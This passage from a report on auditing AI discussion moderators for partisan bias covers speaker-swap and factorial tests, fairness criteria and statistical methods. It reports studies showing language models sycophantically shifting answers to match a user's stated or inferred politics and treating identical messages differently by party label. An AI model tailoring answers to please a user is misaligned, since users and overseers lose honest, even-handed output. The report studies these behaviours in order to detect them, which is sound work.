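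A fixed transcript can't show how participants would have responded to the moderator. If the moderator warns Bill, he might apologise or leave in a real discussion, but the transcript continues as written. The auditor can stop each run at the first intervention, but this leaves out everything that depends on the moderator's earlier actions. Alternatively, a language model can play the participants and respond to the moderator, but then the test also depends on how the model portrays each side.

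Some moves have no equivalent on the other side. If Ann correctly cites a court ruling that upheld an identification law, the auditor needs an equally relevant ruling that Dan can cite correctly. If none exists and the auditor invents one, Dan's claim is false and the moderator is right to correct it.

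## Changing who speaks while keeping the words fixed

If the opponents have no court ruling to match Ann's, an auditor can use a speaker swap, which keeps a message or a whole discussion fixed and changes only the speaker's political identity. The moderator reads Ann's message about the ruling once with "Republican" beside her name and once with "Democrat". Because the words are identical, nobody has to judge whether two messages are equally strong. If the moderator's responses differ consistently over many runs, the label must be the cause.

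Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind that varied the author's nationality rather than party. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model rated each statement once with no author given and once with each of nine different authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author, average agreement was above 90 percent. All four models agreed less when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". Agreement fell most for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. It rated its agreement with one text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the text was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should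 uphold the One-China principle.

Party labels can have similar effects. According to *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts by Spanish party leaders, earlier research found that a party cue changes the sentiment models detect in the same statement. A moderator with that weakness might warn Bill for a sentence it would accept from Dan. (Giving the moderator itself a political persona, as *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) does, is a different test.)

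### Speaker, position and argument

In a real discussion, a moderator that treats Bill worse than Dan may be reacting to Bill's politics, to the position he defends or to the quality of his argument. A factorial design separates these causes by testing every combination. Suppose an auditor writes four messages about the identification requirement, shows each to the moderator many times under each party label, and counts how often the moderator's summary presents the point as sound ("points out" rather than "claims"). The percentages below are invented.

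| Message | Labelled Republican | Labelled Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| For the requirement, strong argument | 60% | 70% |
| For the requirement, weak argument | 30% | 40% |
| Against the requirement, strong argument | 70% | 80% |
| Against the requirement, weak argument | 40% | 50% |

Changing the label shifts the result by 10 points in every row. Changing the position also shifts it by 10, and changing the quality of the argument shifts it by 30. An auditor who only had real discussions would mostly see Republicans arguing for the requirement and Democrats arguing against it. With equally strong arguments, the result would be 60 percent for the Republicans and 80 percent for the Democrats, and the auditor couldn't tell that half the gap comes from the label. If the Republicans in the sample also argued badly, the gap would be 50 points, mostly because of their arguments.

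The effect of the label doesn't have to be the same in every row. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered experiment in which models rated the strength of fixed texts from 0 to 1 under different sources. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security 0.359 when it came from the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it came from the College Republicans. It gave an argument based on civil rights 0.742 and 0.721. The difference between those two gaps is the interaction:

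(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) ≈ −0.30

A fixed dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores by the same amount, so it cannot explain this result. One likely explanation is that the model marked down the first text because CODEPINK was unlikely to write it. Loi considers this explanation supported but not proven. The experiment had no version without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK lost points or the College Republicans gained them. The size of the interaction varied by model. Three of the five chat models had interactions larger than 0.05 on both German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested.

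A moderator with this habit could pass a simple speaker swap. It might penalise Republicans who oppose the requirement and Democrats who support it, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. Carol, if she is a Democrat, would then get worse treatment than Ann or Bill for making the same argument. The moderator would be disadvantaging people who disagree with their own party, who may be the most useful participants in a discussion meant to find common ground.

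### Debates replayed with a language model

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, studied how models respond to left-wing and right-wing speakers over several turns. They began with 5,376 political and economic debates from Debate.org, a website where two people debated a question and readers voted for a winner. The researchers replaced one debater with a language model. The model first stated its own view, then replied to the remaining debater's messages, which the researchers edited only where they no longer made sense as replies to the model. They estimated each debater's politics from the debater's declared ideology and answers to 48 policy questions.

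They then ran about 150,000 controlled conversations in which other language models played the human users. The topics were the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz about economic and social views. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, all of which anyone can download.

A panel of language models sorted the replies into four categories. Suppose Bill argues that an identification requirement protects confidence in elections. A reply that rejects his main point *challenges* it. A reply that broadly agrees but adds a real condition, such as free cards for everyone, *qualifies* it. A reply that endorses the point without reservation *accepts* it, and one that also strengthens or extends it *amplifies* it. The researchers count the last two as adoption. The table shows how much more often the models that wrote the replies adopted the arguments of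 left-wing users than those of right-wing users, after adjustment for differences such as apparent expertise and style.

| Setting | Who chose the position | Gap in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | The original debater | 7.6 (6.1 to 9.2) |
| Simulated users | The user, according to its political profile | 36.5 (33.0 to 40.0) |
| Simulated users | The researchers | 13.6 (11.6 to 15.7) |

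The Debate.org figure comes from real arguments, but the debaters chose their own topics, positions and words. The sample is also unbalanced, with 42.1 percent of debaters on the left, 28.5 percent on the right and only 2.7 percent on the radical right. By the fifth turn, the models adopted the arguments of 39 percent of left-wing users and 15.5 percent of right-wing ones, but only 362 of 7,075 conversations lasted that long. Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for these problems, because no one knows how the models would have replied if someone with different politics had made the same argument.

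When simulated users chose their own positions, those on the left usually defended left-wing positions that the models often already agreed with. This is probably the main reason the gap grew to 36.5 points. To remove this effect, the researchers made users of every political orientation defend both sides of each proposition. For example, a radical-left user and a radical-right user could both deny that a company's only duty is to its shareholders, the first citing the exploitation of workers and the second citing the needs of national industry.

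With positions fixed in this way, the gap fell to 13.6 points. The position mattered about twice as much, since the models were 29.4 points more likely to adopt an argument for a progressive position than for a conservative one. By the last turn, they had adopted arguments from 45.9 percent of radical-right users who defended progressive positions, but from only 37 percent of left-wing users who defended conservative ones. The models were also 9.1 points less likely to adopt arguments from users who wrote short, informal messages with little reasoning than from users who wrote like experts. Controlling for message length barely changed the political gap.

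The experiment with fixed positions changed more than the speaker, because left-wing and right-wing users gave different reasons for the same conclusion. The users never stated their politics. The models may have inferred who was speaking, or they may just have preferred the left-wing reasons. Some of those preferences might be defensible. For instance, the radical-right profile drew on authoritarian and ethnonationalist ideas that many moderators would reject from anyone. The 13.6-point gap compares the ordinary left with the ordinary right, so this problem affects it less, but one side's reasons could still have been better.

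A further test on 50 current policy questions, with Qwen3-32B only, gave slightly different results. The model favoured left-wing users, adopting the arguments of 35 percent of them, and treated centrists and right-wing users almost equally, at 19 percent and 19.2 percent.

### Two speakers in the same conversation

A model that talks to one person might just be agreeing with that person. To check this, Elbouanani and colleagues also put both original debaters in the conversation, with their messages verbatim and in the original order. This setup comes closest to what a moderator sees. The model still preferred left-wing debaters in 61 percent of the eligible comparisons and right-wing debaters in 33 percent. For the radical left and radical right, the figures were 52 and 25 percent.

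In these real debates, the left-wing debater usually took the left-wing position. The researchers therefore ran another 14,880 conversations with two simulated users, swapping the positions and varying who spoke first. Left-leaning users again had higher adoption rates.

The human readers' votes were more evenly spread across the political spectrum, and the model agreed with them on the winner in only 56.9 percent of cases. This suggests that a model's judgement of who argued better is a poor substitute for an audience's. It doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because Debate.org's readers had political views of their own.

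These results are limited evidence about moderators. The models are small and no longer among the best, and language models did the grading. On 100 replies, the graders' decisions about adoption matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false ones) of 93.5 out of 100. But if the remaining errors mostly concerned replies to one side, they could account for part of the gap.

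The greater difficulty is that these models were participants in the argument who had stated a view, and the users were trying to change it. A moderator instructed to stay neutral should endorse nobody, so its adoption rate should be zero for both sides. The gap could still appear in other ways, such as in whom the moderator praises, which arguments it adds, or whether its summary includes Eve's reasons but only Ann's conclusion. Nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the gap would remain.

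The researchers also tested whether further training could change the gap. They trained some copies of two Qwen models on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia, and other copies on the 52,304 matching articles from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Gap before | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
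| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

The researchers say the gap reversed in the smaller model, but −1.2 can't be distinguished from zero (the confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 1.0), so it is safer to say the gap disappeared. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, which suggests that any further training might produce some of the effect. But training on Grokipedia reduced the gap by 14.4 points more than Wikipedia did in the smaller model and 8.5 points more in the larger one. An organisation that adapts a model to its own forum could therefore unintentionally change how the model treats the two sides, and an audit of the original model would not reveal this.

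### Adjusting to the person who asks

A moderator might also treat people differently because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what the user seems to believe or want. Sycophancy arises partly because the people who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with them. It can produce a partisan asymmetry if the model adjusts more to one side than the other. Even a model that adjusted equally to every message would favour the side that wrote more messages.

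In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked standard political survey questions, either alone or after a sentence in which the user identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. On 500 questions that divide American voters, they compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

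Without an introduction, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions, depending on the model. The share rose to between 85 and 93 percent for the self-described progressive and fell to between 14 and 43 percent for the conservative.

The researchers measured these shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move between the answer options to turn one distribution of answers into another, multiplied by how far it has to move. On a scale from 0 to 1, the conservative identity brought the models' answers 0.081 closer to the Republicans', while the progressive identity brought them 0.010 closer to the Democrats', a shift about one-eighth as large.

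That ratio is unstable because the smaller number is close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive identity had no average effect, while the effect of the conservative one hardly changed. The difference is smaller when measured in shares of questions, with the conservative identity moving the models by 28 to 62 percentage points and the progressive one by 10 to 17. The models also had little room to move further left. Still, all six moved further right than left.

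Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models assume a left-leaning auditor when the user gives no introduction, so a progressive introduction adds little information, while a conservative one contradicts the assumption. The most direct evidence comes from asking the models, on the 30 most partisan questions, which answer the user wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the answer Democrats favour 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a stated progressive and 19 percent for a stated conservative. In another test, 94 percent of the models' descriptions of the likely user mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Models that initially leaned further left also shifted more to the right for a conservative (r = 0.80 across the six models).

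This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model may predict that the user wants to hear the Democratic answer only because the model treats that answer as correct. The correlation would also arise if all the models gave conservatives similar answers, because models that started further left would have to shift more to reach them. The models also rated the imagined user's politics at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

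The researchers also tried introductions that were neither academic nor partisan, such as a retiree filling in a postal survey. If the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined academic, the retiree should have received much more conservative answers. The answers moved right by only 0.032, compared with 0.469 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. The study clearly shows that models adjust to a stated identity, but it does not establish how much of their usual lean is an adjustment to an imagined one.

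### How far the findings conflict

Elbouanani and colleagues found that models are more receptive to left-wing users, while Törnberg and Schimmel found that models change their answers more for conservative users. Much of this conflict disappears when we distinguish how much a model agrees with a user from how much it changed its answers to reach that agreement.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides both quantities for GPT-5.5. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, users revealed their views over several messages and then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. It moved 1.6 points towards the liberals and 2.0 towards the conservatives,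 so by that measure it accommodated conservatives slightly more. But its answers to liberals ended up close to their own view, while its answers to conservatives were near the middle of the scale.

Törnberg and Schimmel's own figures show something similar. The models gave self-described progressives answers closer to the Democrats' on 85 to 93 percent of the questions. Ignoring ties, they gave self-described conservatives answers closer to the Republicans' on 57 to 86 percent. The models shifted their answers much more for conservatives than for progressives, but still usually agreed with conservatives less often.

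This doesn't resolve everything, because Elbouanani and colleagues also measured movement. When a model began by disagreeing with the user, left-wing users were 9.4 points more likely than right-wing users to change its position, even when the researchers had assigned the positions. In that experiment, left-wing users had an advantage in both agreement and movement.

The remaining difference may come from how the models learned about the users' politics. Elbouanani and colleagues conveyed those politics through arguments, while Törnberg and Schimmel stated them outright. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two signals separately on 13 models. Each model commented on 450 invented news events, with or without a description of the user's political group and with or without an opinion from the user. Three judge models scored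 the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

The models that reacted most to the group description tended to react least to the opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. For Llama-3.3-70B, the effects of left-wing and right-wing signals differed by 4.6 points for descriptions and 10.3 for opinions. For Kimi-K2.5, the difference was 15.8 points for descriptions, while stated opinions pushed the model in the opposite direction. Qwen3-32B, which Elbouanani and colleagues also tested, reacted to descriptions but barely to opinions (1.1 points), so an experiment that conveys politics only through arguments could miss most of that model's sycophancy. The exact order of the 13 models is uncertain, but the two signals need separate tests.

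Systems also differ in how they respond to a user's politics. On abortion, Timoneda found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave an opinion in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but refused to give one in 97 percent of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 adjusted its answers to conservatives but not to liberals, and Gemma 4 refused to take a side with anyone. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone regardless of their views. Sycophancy therefore has no general direction that an auditor could correct for.

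The two main studies mostly measure different things. Where they do disagree, they also differ in their models, their tasks and how they convey politics. Showing which of these differences matters would take an experiment that used both stated identities and arguments on the same models, and reported both agreement and movement.

It is also unclear how much of this sycophancy would carry over to a moderator. In these experiments the model adjusts to the person asking it a question, but a moderator reads messages from many people, and Ann and Dan are only two of them. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares wrong answers from an outside source with wrong answers from the user, and concludes that deferring to the source and agreeing with the user are not interchangeable.

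### Testing a moderator that sees names and labels

Many discussion platforms show usernames and profiles, and some organisers recruit participants by party and could easily pass that information to the moderator. An auditor of such a system should run each discussion both with and without labels. Comparing the two versions shows whether the moderator treats one side worse than it treats unlabelled speakers or treats the other side better. Loi's experiment could not distinguish between these.

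Suppose the auditor shows the moderator 200 borderline messages twice, once with the speaker labeled a Republican and once a Democrat. The moderator issues a warning under both labels for 20 messages, only under the Republican label for 14, and only under the Democratic label for 4. Its warning rate is therefore 17 percent under the Republican label and 12 percent under the Democratic label. A sign test on the 14-to-4 split gives p ≈ 0.031. Since the messages are identical under both labels, a difference in how rude the two sides are can't explain the result.

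The auditor should include unusual combinations, such as a Democrat who supports the identification requirement. When Fu and colleagues gave a conservative user a left-wing opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right, following the description of the user's group rather than what the user had written. A moderator that did the same might summarise Carol as an opponent of the requirement because most Democrats oppose it. Checking only warnings would miss this, so the auditor should also check how the swap affects summaries and invitations to speak.

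Such errors can also be hard to see in a single response. Fu and colleagues had judges mark responses that left out one side's facts or arguments. A stated opinion raised the share of such responses from 9 to 28 percent, while a group description alone raised it only to 20 percent. A summary can therefore lean towards what the moderator expects of someone while still looking balanced, and the auditor may notice this only by comparing it with the summary produced under the other label.

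The simplest precaution is to hide party labels from the moderator, but this removes only the most obvious signal. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred people's political views from their earlier conversations, and most of those people rated the inferences as somewhat or very accurate. The wording of a message can also reveal its author's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) treats contested terms and loaded premises as sources of political information separate from a user's biography. In the voter-identification chat, a moderator could probably infer as much from "voter suppression" or "election integrity" as from a party label. A speaker swap can't test for this, because it keeps the wording fixed. An auditor would also need versions in which the same person makes the same point in the other side's vocabulary.

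A moderator can consider some facts about a speaker. Loi argues that it is reasonable to consider the source when one can't check a claim directly. If Dan says he has worked at a polling station for twenty years, a moderator has reason to take his account of the queues more seriously, and could say so in a summary. But it should give Bill's experience the same weight, and neither man's experience makes a weak argument stronger. It is hard to think of a reason why the author's party should matter when deciding whether a message is an insult.

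The auditor also has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on two versions of Grok, a few months apart. Grok 3 had adjusted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, the average answer moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the change.

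## Comparing how often each side is interrupted, warned or corrected

Paired prompts and speaker swaps show how a moderator behaves in an auditor's tests. Platforms can also log how the moderator treats participants in real discussions. The obvious way to use these logs is to compare intervention rates, meaning the number of interventions against each side divided by that side's number of messages or speakers.

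Suppose the voter-identification discussion grows to 100 people. Fifty support the requirement and fifty oppose it, and we'll call them the right and the left. Everyone posts 20 messages, so each side posts 1,000. The moderator enforces a civility rule and warns the right for 83 messages and the left for 54, which gives intervention rates of 8.3 and 5.4 percent. Bill would probably conclude that the moderator is biased against his side, but he might be wrong.

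### Assigning people to sides

The safest method is to ask participants, before the discussion starts, which position they hold, because the discussion or the moderator may change their minds. Party registration is a poor substitute, since it would put Carol on the wrong side if she is a Democrat. Undecided participants need their own group.

Researchers working with old logs usually can't ask participants about their politics, so they often have a language model infer each person's politics from what they wrote. In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026), a classifier of this kind reached an F1 score of 0.80 against human labels. Random errors in these labels make the two sides' rates look more alike than they are. If the classifier assigned a fifth of each side's messages to the other side, the auditor would measure rates of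 7.7 and 6.0 percent, and the gap would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.7.

The errors may not be random, though. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of language models as labellers, found that every model it tested on political stances labelled strong stances as closer to neutral than they were. An auditor who relied on such a model would classify some of the most committed people on both sides as neutral. If those people also attract the most warnings, and one side has more such people, the comparison could be badly off in either direction.

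### Choosing what to count

Dividing warnings by words or speakers instead of messages can reverse which side has the higher rate. If the right's messages average 40 words and the left's 20, the right received about 2.1 warnings per 1,000 words and the left 2.7. If the right's 83 warnings went to ten people and the left's 54 went to 27, the moderator warned 20 percent of the people on the right and 54 percent of those on the left.

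A sensible denominator is the number of chances the moderator had to act. A moderator that enforces civility decides after each message whether to act, so it makes sense to count warnings per message. For invitations to speak, it makes more sense to count the times someone had been silent for a while. The number of people warned is still worth reporting, because it shows whether a high rate comes from a few persistent offenders.

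The moderator's interventions can also change how many messages each side posts, which is the denominator of the intervention rate. If right-wing users stop posting after unfair warnings, the right's later messages come from people the moderator has left alone, and the right's rate falls. An auditor should therefore check how many people on each side stopped posting after an intervention.

Helpful and restrictive interventions should be counted separately. If a moderator gives right-wing participants 60 warnings and 20 invitations, and left-wing participants 20 warnings and 60 invitations, it has intervened 80 times on each side without treating them evenly. Errors also differ in the harm they do. An undeserved warning is worse than an unnecessary invitation, but a missed invitation can keep someone out of the discussion altogether. Suggested rewordings are best counted apart from both, since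 it is often unclear whether they help the recipient.

### What an intervention rate is made of

An intervention rate mixes how a side behaved with how the moderator treated it. Some interventions respond to real violations and the rest are false alarms, so:

intervention rate = catch rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

Suppose independent readers label all 2,000 messages and find that 80 on the right and 40 on the left break the civility rule. The base rates are then 8 and 4 percent. They also find that, on each side, the moderator caught 75 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of the other messages.

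Right: 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.025 × 0.92 = 0.083

Left: 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.025 × 0.96 = 0.054

The last column of the table shows what happens if the operator makes the moderator warn both sides equally often.

| | Right | Left | Right, held to 54 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Violations caught | 60 (75%) | 30 (75%) | 31 (39%) |
| False alarms | 23 (2.5%) | 24 (2.5%) | 23 (2.5%) |
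| Warnings | 83 | 54 | 54 |
| Share of warnings justified | 72% | 56% | 57% |

The moderator made errors at the same rate on both sides, so the whole 2.9-point gap comes from the difference in base rates. When error rates are equal, the gap in intervention rates is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates. Here, that is (0.75 − 0.025) × (0.08 − 0.04) = 0.029.

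In the same log, the moderator raised almost the same number of false alarms on each side, 23 and 24. Eve could still use the log to argue that the moderator is biased against the left, because only 56 percent of the warnings to the left were justified, compared with 72 percent of those to the right. That gap exists only because the left committed fewer violations, so false alarms make up a larger share of its warnings.

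If the operator responds to Bill's complaint by capping the right at 54 warnings, and the 23 false alarms stay, only 31 warnings remain for the right's 80 violations. The moderator then catches 39 percent of violations on the right and 75 percent on the left. People on the left face 49 violations from the right that go without a warning, up from 20, while people on the right still face 10 from the left. The operator could instead raise the left to 83 warnings. If the moderator caught no more of the left's violations than before, 53 of those warnings would be false alarms, and the share of the left's civil messages that draw a warning would rise from 2.5 to 5.5 percent.

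In real discussions, the auditor can't assume which side has the higher base rate. "F*** You Biden" (2026), a study of election posts on X, cites earlier research on 2020 Twitter discussions. In that research, both Democratic and Republican accounts tended to be more toxic when replying to the other party than to their own, and the difference was larger for Democrats. A base rate measured among people talking to their own side may therefore not apply to a mixed discussion.

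Measuring base rates properly takes a lot of reading, because missed violations are among the messages the moderator left alone. In the example, the moderator missed 20 violations among 917 such messages on the right and 10 among 946 on the left. If the readers sampled 200 of these messages from each side, they would expect to find about four violations on the right and two on the left, too few to compare catch rates.

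*Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) kept only comments in the top tenth of scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. That is reasonable for a study of extreme incivility, but in an audit it would discard violations that the classifier failed to detect, and the moderator may well have missed the same ones.

Moderation can affect the two sides unequally even when its error rates are equal. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) mathematically models a platform that removes only toxic posts. Readers in both ideological groups benefit from less toxicity, but stricter moderation widens the gap between them, because the remaining posts suit the minority less well and its members then post less. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect on any real platform is unknown.

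### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Bill and Eve can both cite accurate figures because they mean different things by equal treatment. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines several criteria for equal treatment in the scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Applied to a moderator, *statistical parity* means intervening against both sides at the same rate, which is what Bill wants. *Predictive parity* means that the same share of interventions is justified on each side, which is what Eve wants. *Error rate balance* means that catch rates and false alarm rates are the same for both sides. The moderator in the example meets only this last criterion.

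Chouldechova shows that the quantities are linked by an equation, which in this report's terms is:

false alarm rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − share justified) / share justified × catch rate

If both sides have the same share of justified warnings and the same catch rate, the side with the higher base rate must have the higher false alarm rate. To give Eve her 72 percent without changing the left's catch rate, the moderator would have to cut its false alarm rate on the left to 1.2 percent. A civil message from the right would then be twice as likely as one from the left to draw a warning. Catching more of the left's violations wouldn't be enough. Even if the moderator caught all 40, the 24 false alarms would limit the share of justified warnings to 62.5 percent.

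The same conflict arose in a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when reoffending rates differ like this, equally accurate ratings must produce some imbalance in error rates.

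Many moderators score a message before they decide whether to act. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that even a well-designed score can't avoid the conflict, except in two cases. They require the score to be calibrated, so that on each side, 70 percent of the messages scored 0.7 are violations. They also require the average score for violations to be the same on both sides, and likewise the average score for civil messages.

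The worked example shows why these requirements clash. If the scores are calibrated, a side's average score equals its base rate, which is 0.08 for the right and 0.04 for the left. Let *v* be the average score of violations and *c* the average score of civil messages, each the same for both sides. Then:

0.08 = 0.08*v* + 0.92*c*

0.04 = 0.04*v* + 0.96*c*

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives *c* = 0, so *v* = 1. The moderator would have to give every civil message a score of 0 and every violation a score of 1. The requirements can therefore all hold only if the moderator never makes a mistake or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all the requirements only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

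The proofs do not determine which criterion to give up. For civility warnings, there is a good case for equal error rates, because people who follow the rule then run the same risk of an undeserved warning whichever side they are on. But that case depends on the reference labels being right, and people in the chat see only the warnings, not the error rates.

### Outcome tests

An auditor who doesn't have the resources to label the messages the moderator left alone can still check the ones it acted on with an outcome test, which compares the share of justified decisions between groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test for bank loans, reasoning that if minority borrowers repay more reliably than white ones, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. For warnings the reasoning is reversed. If one side's warnings are less often justified, the moderator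 may be applying a lower bar for warning that side. In the example, the test points to bias against the left.

The outcome test can be wrong even with perfect data. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. Suppose each white driver has either a 1 or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. Officers apply the same standard to all drivers, searching everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. Their searches succeed 75 percent of the time with white drivers and 50 percent with black drivers, so the test wrongly indicates bias against black drivers.

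This problem, known as infra-marginality, arises because an outcome test averages over all comments above the threshold for a warning, while bias depends on where that threshold is. If one side's violations were mostly blatant insults and the other's mostly sarcasm, a moderator could produce the same pattern while holding both sides to the same standard. Blatant insults are easier to identify, so more of the warnings for them would be justified.

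*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proves that combining an outcome test with a comparison of rates can solve this problem. Under a condition on the data, at least one of the two tests must be correct, so an auditor can trust them when they agree. They would agree on bias against the right if the right were warned at a higher rate and a smaller share of its warnings were justified. In the worked example, the comparison of rates points to bias against the right and the outcome test points to bias against the left, so the auditor can't conclude anything from them.

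The condition is that the proportion of messages from the right either never falls or never rises as the likelihood of a violation, judged by what the moderator can see, increases. This can fail if violations are easier to recognise on one side. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which officers search one group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, even though they require less suspicion to search the other group. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly held in data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops, but it may not hold for political arguments.

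If an AI moderator acts only on scores above a cut-off, as Córdova and colleagues' does, an auditor may be able to test directly whether it holds both sides to the same standard. The auditor could label messages that scored just above and just below the cut-off and check whether the same proportion were violations on the left and on the right. If 70 percent of such messages from the left were violations but only 40 percent of those from the right, the moderator would be acting on weaker grounds against the right. Because this test compares only borderline cases, it largely avoids infra-marginality.

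### How much could be chance

Even a comparison of raw rates is uncertain. If the 2,000 messages in the example were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.083 × 0.917/1,000 + 0.054 × 0.946/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.1 points, so the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

But the messages come from only 100 people, and someone who gets one warning is more likely to get another. The usual correction for this clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of messages per speaker and *ρ* is the correlation between messages from the same speaker. With 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which makes 1,000 messages about as informative as 345 independent ones. The interval widens to between −0.9 and 6.7 points, which includes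 zero, so chance alone could explain the gap.

Recruiting more people narrows the interval much more than collecting more messages from the same people. With 40 messages from each of the 100 speakers, the interval would still include zero, at −0.6 to 6.4 points. The same total number of messages from 200 speakers, at 20 each, would give an interval of 0.2 to 5.6. When a log covers many separate discussions, treating each discussion as the unit of analysis is safer, as with mirrored transcripts.

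Error rates are harder to estimate than raw rates because violations are rare. The moderator in the example caught exactly 75 percent of violations on both sides, but there were only 80 violations on the right and 40 on the left. Even ignoring clustering, the 95 percent interval for the difference extends 16 points in either direction. An auditor with these figures could not rule out that the moderator was considerably more lenient towards one side. The 17-point difference in justified warnings behind Eve's argument is also imprecise, with an interval from just above zero to 33 points.

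### False alarms in political discussions

Research on asymmetries in automated moderation mostly tests how models classify single comments, not how they act in a live discussion. Much of it is also out of date, because the models are several generations old. In *Danger in the Machine*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2023) found that OpenAI's moderation system flagged negative comments about some demographic groups as hateful but did not flag identical comments about others.

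Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, directly tested the effect of party labels. They took 5,000 news-site comments that human raters had judged harmless, so every flag counted as a false alarm. They introduced each comment with a sentence such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented". The neutral version replaced the topic with "something" and the party label with "someone".

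| Comment attributed to | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

All three models raised more false alarms for Republicans than for Democrats. The difference for GPT-4 Turbo was only 8 comments out of 5,000, which could easily be chance, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 39. In the worked example, a gap as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's would add about seven warnings to the right's 83. This asymmetry is real but much smaller than the effect of the difference in base rates, which accounted for 29 warnings.

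Attributing the comments to a politician in a discussion about politics also raised false alarms in all three models, by 0.26 to 0.90 points over the neutral version. Wang and colleagues then had the models imagine who might have written each comment. The imagined scenes involved debates, conspiracies and politics more often for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly passed. This tendency was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo, even though it raised fewer false alarms overall, so a model with a lower error rate may still spread its errors unevenly.

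A moderator can also wrongly flag one side more often without reacting to its politics. In the same study, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 49 percent of harmless news comments that contained an offensive word, compared with 5.6 percent of those that didn't. If people on one side swear more without attacking anyone, they will get more undeserved warnings.

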